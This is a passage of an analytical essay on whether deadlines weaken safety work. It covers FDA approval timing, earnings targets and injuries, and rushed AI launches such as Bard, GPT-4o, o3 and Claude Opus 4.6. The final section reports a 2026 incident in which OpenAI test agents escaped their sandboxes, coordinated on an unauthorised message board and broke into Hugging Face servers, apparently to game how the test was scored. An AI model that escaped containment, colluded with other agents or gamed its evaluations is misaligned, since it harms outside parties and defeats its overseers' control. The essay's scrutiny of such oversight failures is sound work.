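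The difference was also greater in years when the rush was worse. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, drugs approved that month had about 10% more reports. This is consistent with reviewers looking less carefully at each application when they had more to finish.

### Other explanations for the December result

Cohen and colleagues tested whether regulators might be leaving their hardest cases until the end of the year. They found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, in either their chemistry or their biological target. The December drugs also showed no sign of having spent unusually long under review.

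Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them. When the researchers adjusted for the number of US prescriptions, the December difference grew to about 41%.

Companies might also time weak applications so that overworked reviewers would reach them in December. To test this, Cohen and colleagues calculated when the FDA would have decided each application if it had met its target times exactly. Drugs due in December did not have significantly more reports than others, but the estimate ranges from 41% fewer reports to 31% more, so the test can't rule out an effect as large as the main one.

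A more serious problem appears in the appendix. American regulators don't rush before Lunar New Year, so drugs they approve that week should be no more dangerous than others. Cohen and colleagues found this to be true for side-effect reports as a whole, but drugs approved that week had about 67% more reports involving deaths, a statistically significant difference. The December increase in death reports was about 24%. Because the method produced a large effect where there should be none, it may also produce false effects elsewhere.

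One possible reason is that the analysis counts a drug once for every disease it treats, which turns roughly 3,300 American approvals into more than 9,000 observations. These observations are not independent, because a dangerous drug raises the count for all its diseases. The calculation accounts for similarities between drugs for the same disease but not for this repetition, so the confidence intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

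Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. For the lower figure, they multiplied 77 December drugs a year by 1,200 reports per drug and by the 20% increase, which gives about 18,500 extra reports. They then took 7.6% of that total, the share of American reports that involve a death. The calculation assumes that the rush caused the whole increase and that the drug caused each reported death, although reports record only suspected links. It also omits patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues accept that a hurried review could do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious.

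### Approvals just before a legal deadline

The FDA also has formal deadlines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay it fees, and in return it promises to decide most applications within a fixed time, now six months for priority drugs and ten for the rest. Missing the targets could cost it tens of millions of dollars in funding.

The law clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). After the law, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chance of approval had fallen almost twelvefold from that peak. Before the law, the chance of approval did not peak in the sixth month.

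The claim that the hurried drugs were less safe is much more controversial. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved close to the deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. A black box warning is the strongest kind the FDA puts on a label.

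The FDA replied within a day that it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton added that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. If so, the study would be comparing ordinary drugs with a few unusual ones. But Carpenter's team placed only 88 of its 314 drugs near the deadline, so the two sides evidently sorted the drugs differently.

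Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records also omitted many. The new figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before deadlines and 5% of the 226 others.

Researchers usually express such differences as an odds ratio, which is one group's odds divided by the other's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 15% corresponds to odds of 15 to 85. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The published percentages give a ratio of about 5.3 before the correction and 3.4 after it. The corrected percentages correspond to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, which gives a confidence interval of about 1.5 to 7.9. The link therefore remained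 after the correction, but reclassifying a few more drugs could have changed its size considerably.

In a 2012 study of 337 drugs, Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds ratio was 3.27 for a new black box warning (confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 8.7) and 6.92 for a safety withdrawal (roughly 1.5 to 32). These intervals are again wide.

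They also suggest how rushing might cause harm. Reviewers settle a drug's label, including its doses and warnings, at the end of the process. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors who ran the survey found a "rush to finalize drug labels". After the law, the FDA also consulted its outside expert committees about fewer drugs. Drugs approved near the deadline seemed especially likely to miss this consultation, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two analyses.

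### The regulator's reanalysis

In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the 2012 study's conclusion. They report that its data contained clear errors and that its analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected both, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), a larger FDA team, then used the agency's internal records for *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, which followed 219 drugs that companies had submitted since late 1997 and launched by the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new black box warnings. The timing of the review made no detectable difference. Priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a new warning, and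 the factor was slightly larger for drugs that already had a warning when they were approved.

The FDA had better records than Carpenter, but it also had an interest in showing that its deadlines were harmless. Its sample was smaller, and with only 11 withdrawals, its analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of warnings between drugs the FDA approved before and after the 1992 law. This finding is less relevant to deadlines than it looks, because the law's fees also paid for more reviewers. Average safety could therefore have stayed the same even if the FDA rushed some decisions.

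Work from outside this dispute gives Carpenter some support. According to Healio (2017), Downing and colleagues followed new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and classed 23.6% of them as near-deadline approvals. About a third of all the drugs had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a warning or a milder safety announcement. The near-deadline drugs had more of these events than the rest.

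More recent research shows why the comparison is difficult. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* covers 560 drugs, 23.2% of which later prompted the FDA to act on safety. In a subset of 260, reviews of more than 400 days were associated with much earlier safety actions, according to the trade publication AJMC. Reviewers probably took longer because those drugs were harder to judge, since the extra time surely didn't make them dangerous. Drugs still under review as their deadlines approach might also be harder to judge.

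Both sides agree that approvals cluster before the deadline. Some evidence suggests that drugs approved then are less safe, but the effect is probably smaller than the published odds ratios indicate. Cohen and colleagues avoid part of the confounding, because how difficult a drug is to review has no obvious connection with Thanksgiving.

### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

Unlike regulators, companies have profits to protect, and many are expected to meet stock market analysts' earnings forecasts every quarter. If a company misses its forecast even narrowly, investors can respond by selling its shares. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed a forecast for late 2004 by one cent.

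Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether pressure to meet earnings expectations leads to more worker injuries. They matched the earnings of American companies with the government workplace safety agency's injury records for individual factories and other sites.

Caskey and Ozel focused on companies that exactly met or just beat the earnings forecast, because these were the most likely to have strained to reach it. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports a median of 4.24 injuries a year per 100 employees at these companies' sites, against 3.69 at other companies. At a site with 1,000 workers, that difference would mean five or six more injuries a year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel put the increase at roughly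 12%.

The comparison group makes this more convincing because it includes both companies that missed the forecast and companies that beat it comfortably. Injuries were highest among the companies in between, which met or narrowly beat the forecast and for which the target mattered most. If bad management caused both poor earnings and more accidents, injuries should have been highest among the companies that missed. Some companies that missed probably cut corners too, which would make the measured difference too small.

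In their CLS Blue Sky Blog article, Caskey and Ozel also report some evidence of how injuries rose at these companies. The injuries were linked to cuts in optional spending, which can include training and supervision, and to higher output per worker. The increase was smaller in three settings where someone had a strong reason to keep paying attention to safety: heavily unionized industries, states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and companies that depended on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

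None of this proves that the target caused the injuries. A surge in orders could make a factory busier and more dangerous while also raising its earnings just enough to meet the forecast. Attention from analysts may well have the opposite effect to pressure to meet a specific target. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, and more discussion of safety on their earnings calls.

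### How large the effects are

The more believable estimates are modest. Drugs approved in December have about 20% more side-effect reports, and companies that barely meet their forecasts have roughly 12% more injuries. The odds ratios of three to seven for drugs approved near a deadline are much larger, but they are based on a few dozen cases at most, and the FDA could not reproduce them. Even a modest increase can harm many people when a product reaches millions.

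All these studies are observational. Nobody randomly assigned drugs to December or companies to difficult forecasts, as psychologists did with goals in the word-puzzle experiment. Together, the studies make it likely that deadlines and targets harm safety somewhat outside the laboratory, because the same pattern appears in different countries and industries and tends to be stronger where the pressure is greater. They do not provide a percentage that could be applied to an AI launch.

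### What AI companies would have to release

A similar study of AI would need records that developers mostly keep to themselves. For each planned release, researchers would need:

- the original launch date, every later change to it and the reasons;
- the planned and actual dates of each evaluation, and any work the company dropped;
- the date and outcome of each sign-off;
- the model's capability level under the company's safety framework;
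- how many people used the model after launch, and how much;
- every known safety incident, with its date, its severity and how the company found it.

The list has to include models that the company delayed or cancelled. Cohen and colleagues could not see when regulators rejected a drug, so they could not tell whether a December rush also produced hasty rejections. The list also needs usage figures, because a popular model can have more incidents than a rarely used one even if it is safer.

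Even with complete records, there may be too few launches to detect the effect of hurrying. If 5% of unhurried releases led to a serious incident and hurrying tripled that to 15%, researchers would need about 140 releases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If hurrying raised the rate only to 6%, they would need more than 8,000 of each. Companies would therefore have to pool their data, and researchers would have to count common, minor failures, such as users getting past a safeguard, instead of rare disasters. The drug side-effect reports were a measure of this kind, averaging about 1,200 per drug.

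The most useful launches to study would be those whose dates didn't depend on the model, such as a release tied to a conference the company had booked a year earlier. If the company chose the date after seeing test results, it might give a troublesome model more time. Longer testing would then correlate with more incidents, as the longest reviews did for drugs.

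## AI launches with shortened safety reviews

AI developers keep their launch records private, so outsiders know about rushed launches mainly from employees who talked to journalists, often anonymously, and from the companies' replies. This evidence is much thinner than what investigators had after the Columbia shuttle disaster. For a few launches, though, it is enough to examine who set the date and could have moved it, what safety work the company had planned, and whether the date was why some of that work suffered.

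### Bard and Bing, 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no comparable public product. That December, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and decided to accept more risk, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. Employees said the leaders thought the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment".

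Google scored its products' readiness for release in several categories. Some categories, such as child safety, still required 100%. Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told a meeting that month that a score of 80% or 85% for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch. She suggested that compromises might be necessary to release products faster. If Google accepted the lower score, it changed a threshold to save time, but Bloomberg did not report the score of Google's chatbot, Bard.

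In March 2023, two reviewers in Gennai's group recommended blocking Bard's release. Employees had been trying the chatbot, and one reported that it regularly answered questions about how to land a plane with advice that would cause a crash. Two people familiar with the review told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. The newspaper's account, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, also describes a meeting where Google's top lawyer told executives that chief executive Sundar Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

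Gennai told the New York Times that the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to release an experiment, and that the edits corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed further risks. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders saw the resulting analysis and approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. In Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023), a Google representative described the release as cautious and limited.

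In these statements, Gennai did not deny removing the recommendation. The dispute is about whether the reviewers had the right to make it. This is hard to settle because Google had promised so little, and two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products. The senior leaders may have known about the reviewers' objection from other sources, since nearly 7,000 people had viewed an internal message in February that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

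A Google employee told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its AI projects and was "trying to respond super quickly", but nobody has reported a fixed date that Google had to meet. Google's leaders created this hurry and could have waited. The reporters did not trace any injury to Bard's answers.

Microsoft had launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February, also after internal warnings. The New York Times quotes an email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later". Schillace sent the email in March, after the launch, so it shows how at least one executive thought about speed but can't explain the decision to launch. Five current and former employees said Microsoft did not consistently enforce its AI guidelines. Natasha Crampton, who was in charge of responsible AI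 there, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing. None of these accounts identifies a safety check that Microsoft dropped to meet the February date.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, which OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. It had since adopted the first version of its safety framework, and GPT-4o was the first major opportunity to apply it.

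That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry so that OpenAI could meet a May launch date set by its leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the model before this testing began, according to the article. One of the three people said the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe" and "basically failed at the process".

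OpenAI denied cutting corners on safety, though its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Held said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, internally and externally, and had withheld some multimedia features to continue safety work on them.

A member of the team that ran the evaluations, speaking anonymously as its representative, gave the newspaper a more detailed account. The team realised that time would be tight, and in April the representative discussed this with senior leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed the tests so that it could start as soon as the model arrived. It also scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at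 a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The representative said one week had been enough to complete the tests. They admitted, however, that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". The team's reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again", and Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The team could have run every test on its list in a week, especially with evaluators working in parallel, and still had too little time to think about the results or investigate an odd score. The representative said the team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Time for analysis was probably the clearest cut in this case.

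The fallback plan was a sensible precaution. After a bad result, OpenAI would have lost some of the model's improvements but kept its launch date, so testers had less reason to fear reporting one. The plan also makes the party look less damning, because OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found. However, under a plan like this, evaluations can change which version the company releases but are unlikely to delay the launch. The plan also works only if testers notice a problem within the week.

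OpenAI's leaders chose the launch date, and none of the people quoted mentioned a contract or law that prevented them from moving it. Unhappy employees and a company representative agree that the date shortened the time for testing, which is unusually good evidence that it did. But it is unclear how much testing OpenAI cut, because The Washington Post did not say how long the tests were supposed to take, and the framework required some of the more expensive checks, such as outside auditors, only if the risks seemed high enough. The employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and the newspaper did not report any catastrophic risk that the testers had missed.

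### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch up to May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time to look for ways the model could cause harm.

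If this is true, it explains who moved the date and why. But the family cites no document or witness for the earlier plan or for what Altman knew about Google's event. They cite unnamed "reports" for the claim that OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation" into a week. The Washington Post had reported that the evaluation took a week, but not that months had been planned for it.

Other lawsuits repeat the allegation but add little evidence, because they rely on the same newspaper article. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), brought on behalf of a woman whose daughter died in July 2025, again describes months of testing compressed into a week and quotes the same remark about the party.

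The Raine family's other evidence about the launch is also weaker than it looks. They write that the launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of safety researchers, beginning with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who resigned the day after. But according to the Washington Post, Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman returned as chief executive the previous November. They also quote former research engineer William Saunders, who described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Saunders had left in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o's launch, so his remark is better evidence of an earlier pattern. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, did resign within days of the launch, but when he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", he was criticizing OpenAI's priorities in general.

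Linking the deaths to the shortened tests is harder still. According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI's original framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these risks concerns how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user over several months. A second or third week of the same tests would probably not have revealed the problem. The extra time that Altman allegedly refused might have, because the testers would have used it to look more broadly for ways the model could cause harm.

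The family's strongest technical argument is about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o's responses to self-harm requests. They infer from its later publications that it used single questions, on which the model scored 100%. The same model scored 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in conversations with several turns. On the day the family filed the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A rushed team may well choose the simpler test, but a team with plenty of time may also choose it because it hasn't thought of the harder one.

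The family alleges that haste forced OpenAI to write contradictory rules for the model, which required it both to refuse requests for help with self-harm and to assume that users had good intentions. But they also offer a competing explanation in the complaint, alleging that OpenAI deliberately removed rules against discussing suicide to keep users engaged. More time would have helped with the contradictory rules, but would not necessarily have prevented a deliberate decision to remove rules.

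OpenAI also kept changing GPT-4o after the launch. In its account of the Carrier case, Tech Justice Law says ChatGPT replied appropriately to the daughter throughout 2024, and blames later updates for the change. OpenAI withdrew one of these updates, released in April 2025, because it made the model too agreeable. If this account is right, the May 2024 deadline was at most a distant cause, and how OpenAI tested each update matters at least as much.

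OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy but said that the teenager had shown serious risk factors for years before using ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The number of lawsuits against OpenAI has grown quickly, but the cases have moved slowly. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases in January 2026, including the Raine family's. By August, the court was approving the plaintiffs' lead legal team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On October 14, eight state attorneys general filed separate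 suits that accuse OpenAI of, among other things, moving from one release to the next without enough safety testing. Private plaintiffs filed four new suits in San Francisco the same day, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

None of these steps settles whether Altman moved the date, but the plaintiffs may eventually get documents that do. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that they will seek OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and its messages about product plans. An April 2024 message asking for more time, along with the reply, would be better evidence than anything now public.

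### Testing times in 2025

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and said the shorter times applied to both staff and outside groups, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person involved in testing o3, which OpenAI had not yet released, told the newspaper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Windows Central also quotes this person calling the approach "reckless" and blaming demand for the model.

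The newspaper compared this with GPT-4's six months of testing, in which some dangers emerged only after two months. The comparison probably exaggerates the cut. GPT-4's testers had to work out many of their methods as they went, while o3's testers could start with existing tests. GPT-4's testers also may not have worked continuously throughout their six months of access. OpenAI's reply that automation had made testing faster is therefore partly convincing, at least for tests that software can run.

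OpenAI had committed to testing models after fine-tuning them to bring out hidden abilities, but according to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that it had done so only with older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

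This is a better example of a safety shortcut than the months-to-days comparison, because OpenAI had committed to a test that it apparently didn't run. When OpenAI published a revised safety framework a few days later, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that it had dropped the promise to test fine-tuned models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete the company's safety practices remained "really rigorous" and that it was not very fair to describe its testing as reduced.

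The Financial Times's sources blamed the hurry on competition with Meta, Google and xAI. The published summaries of the article do not say who chose o3's launch date or whether anyone asked to move it, and they do not link any harm to the shorter tests. The article is good evidence that testing times fell across several models but weak evidence about any single deadline.

That spring, several companies also published safety reports late or not at all. Obsolete reported that OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its safety report, even though OpenAI classed the tool as a frontier model in that report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no separate report and said it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model available, and had not published a safety report for it by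 mid-April. OpenAI and Google had both made public commitments about safety reports.

A late report doesn't prove that the company skipped tests, since the company may have finished them and been slow to write them up. But until the report comes out, people are using a model whose safety claims outsiders can't check. Nobody reported that a deadline caused these delays, though a company that can't both finish the report and launch on time has an obvious reason to delay the report.

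### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

Anthropic raised the problem itself in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas in the earlier cases employees or families complained and the company defended itself. Anthropic wrote that its staff used the model "extensively" and "under time pressure" to repair the software that was evaluating it, and that they also had the model analyse results. It warned that while development schedules remain compressed, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

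Anthropic judged the risk from this to be small because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is somewhat circular, since some of the evidence may have come from software that the model had helped to repair. A check by people or by a different model would be more convincing. Anthropic did have outside testers examine Opus 4.6, and staff had used it in internal trials, so its judgement did not depend entirely on that software.

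The system card does not mention any dropped tests. It describes the safety evaluation as the most comprehensive Anthropic had attempted. Fitting more tests into the schedule may partly explain the pressure. If there was a shortcut, it was in how carefully people checked the code and the results. Anthropic did not disclose who set the launch date, why it was tight, or whether anyone asked for more time. It reported no harm from the arrangement.

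Time pressure matters more when the evidence requires judgement, as it did for Opus 4.6. Anthropic requires stronger safeguards for a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely at the company. Opus 4.6 scored roughly at the level where automated tests could no longer easily rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on general impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do the whole job. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy made the final decision. Unlike automated test scores, which do not depend on how rushed the operators are, the survey answers might have been different if the busy employees had been given another month with the model.

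Anthropic had also promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every model more capable than its previous one. It said this report was ready by the launch, but published it afterwards, on about February 10. In the report, Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". This is a mild case of late publication, because Anthropic had announced the delay and may have used the report when deciding whether to launch.

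### Launches that companies delayed

The cases above are not a fair sample of AI launches. Employees go to journalists when they are unhappy, and a launch with enough testing rarely makes the news. Some companies have also held models or features back for safety reasons.

In 2019, OpenAI declined to release GPT-2, an early text generator, because it considered the model too dangerous. A few months later, two students built a model that performed about as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes that the decision to withhold GPT-2 brought OpenAI enormous attention, so caution isn't always bad for business. The episode also illustrates the usual argument against waiting, that somebody else may soon release the same thing.

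Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but did not release it to the public. Three people with knowledge of the process told the New York Times that Google considered it too risky. Three years later, Google launched a similar product, Bard. Bard may have had better safeguards, but the most obvious change since 2020 was the release of ChatGPT.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 but postponed its new voice feature to the autumn because safety tests were still under way. The Decoder treats the delay as another sign of the rush, since users had expected the feature immediately. It can equally be seen as the right way to handle a launch date that nobody wants to move, because OpenAI held back the part that needed more work and released the rest.

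The model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew from its own staff in 2026 is another example. It could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Before restoring access, OpenAI built a new monitoring system and tested it by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. No customers were waiting for the model, and OpenAI had not announced a release date.

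In most of these cases, the company risked relatively little by waiting. GPT-2 and Meena had no popular rival at the time, and the internal model had no public deadline. The voice feature is the exception, though OpenAI had already launched the main product. These cases show that companies will delay for safety, but not how often they do so when a competitor is about to launch and the whole product is at stake.

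### Competition or the launch date?

The table lists the main cases, with the delayed releases at the bottom.

| Case | Who set the date | What happened to the safety work | Source of the account | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Leaders wanted speed, with no fixed date reported | A manager removed advice to block the launch | Two people familiar with the review | Reviewers were not meant to advise on launching an experiment |
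| GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI's leaders | Tests for catastrophic risks had to fit into one week | Three people familiar with the matter and a company representative | The team completed the tests and cut no corners |
| o3, 2025 | Not reported | Testers had days | Eight people familiar with the matter | Automation made testing faster |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Not disclosed | The model helped to repair its own tests | Anthropic | The risk was not significant |
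| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | OpenAI withheld the model | OpenAI | The model was too dangerous |
| Meena, 2020 | No release date reported | Google withheld the chatbot | Three people familiar with the process | Not reported |
| GPT-4o voice, 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI postponed the feature | OpenAI | Safety tests were continuing |
| Long-running model, 2026 | No public date | OpenAI paused staff access | OpenAI | The model had behaved in unwanted ways |

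Nobody has shown that a shortened review in any of these cases led to an injury. Plaintiffs suing over GPT-4o claim that its shortened review did, but the courts have not ruled on this.

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that companies cut safety work because they fear losing to a rival, and that launch dates only reflect that fear. If so, a company that abolished its deadlines would hurry just as much.

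A good deal of evidence suggests that competition leads AI developers to release products sooner. Google held back Meena but later released Bard, and the simplest explanation for the change is that a competitor had arrived. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by saying publicly that OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward (Fortune, 2025).

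Competition and a fixed launch date can each reduce testing time. Suppose a company would normally plan six weeks of testing but plans only four because of a rival's progress. If the model then arrives three weeks late and the launch date stays the same, only one week of testing remains. Competition removed two weeks, and keeping the launch date removed three. Even with the same rival, the company could have tested for four weeks by launching three weeks later.

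Competition may also be why the company refuses to move the date, in which case competition accounts for all five weeks. The Raine family's allegation fits this case, because a launch timed for the day before Google's event would lose much of its purpose if it slipped by a week. If the family is right, competition determined GPT-4o's launch date and also made it hard to change. So far, there is much stronger evidence that the date left less time for testing than that OpenAI chose it because of Google.

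Deadlines and competition can each do harm without the other. NASA had a deadline but no rival for Node 2, and drug regulators don't compete to approve medicines before Christmas. Bard is the best example of competition doing harm without a fixed date. Gennai reportedly changed the review after executives had made AI releases the company's priority, and no account includes a date that Google had to meet.

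Competition is therefore probably the main reason that AI companies choose early launch dates, and the date largely determines who bears the consequences when the work runs late, so improving how companies handle dates is worthwhile even if the race continues. OpenAI hurried the main tests of GPT-4o but postponed the voice feature, which gave the voice tests more time, although it faced the same competitors in both cases.

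## Release schedules and the 2026 security failure at OpenAI

A tight launch date usually harms safety by leaving testers too little time to find a model's faults. At OpenAI in 2026, the schedule may also have made the tests more dangerous. To find out what a model could do for a criminal, testers have to switch off some of the safeguards that protect customers. If they then don't watch the model closely, the test can do damage even before release.

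### The employees' warning

Months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures afterwards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

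The newspaper had seen the employees' emails, but it is less clear whether it also saw the executives' answer in writing or heard about it from the employees. The published accounts do not name the executives, the models or the release date, or list the protections the employees wanted.

Even so, this case comes closer than any other public case to the best evidence about a deadline, which would be a request made at the time and the reply to it. In the GPT-4o case, the claim that an executive refused safety staff more time comes only from a lawsuit.

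A longer Chinese summary of the story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that staff had raised concerns for months about the testing. The two employees said OpenAI ignored the problem or acted too slowly each time. Employees also said that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

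OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its security practices faster. In the published accounts of his reply, he neither denied nor explained the exchange with the two employees.

The newspaper presents the exchange as part of a wider neglect of security. For instance, researchers at the security company Hacktron said that when they reported a way into OpenAI's systems in July, OpenAI at first questioned their method. In 凤凰网's rendering, Stuckey called the lengths they had gone to "sad". He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. This shows that OpenAI could be slow to accept bad news, but nobody has connected it to a launch date.

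### The July 2026 breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and reduced their safeguards so the results would reflect their full abilities. Some of the agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into part of OpenAI's research systems.

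No human directed the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

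Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for another way to pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The attack did not raise the agents' scores.

OpenAI had several opportunities to notice the problem earlier. The table summarises the main ones from OpenAI's technical report.

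| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A staff team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling security incidents in early July still did not know about the board or understand its importance |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
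| July 5 | Staff investigating an outage found that somebody had taken control of a shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| July 19 | A security tool raised another alert | OpenAI stopped the test and found the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 |

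Agents were back on the internet on July 8, one day after testing resumed. The decision to let the test continue on June 27 and the quick restart both look rushed, but OpenAI has not attributed either decision to its release schedule, and the staff who restarted the test may have believed they had fixed the problem.

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to a faster response. The admission is plainer in the summary it published the same day, which uses "should have".

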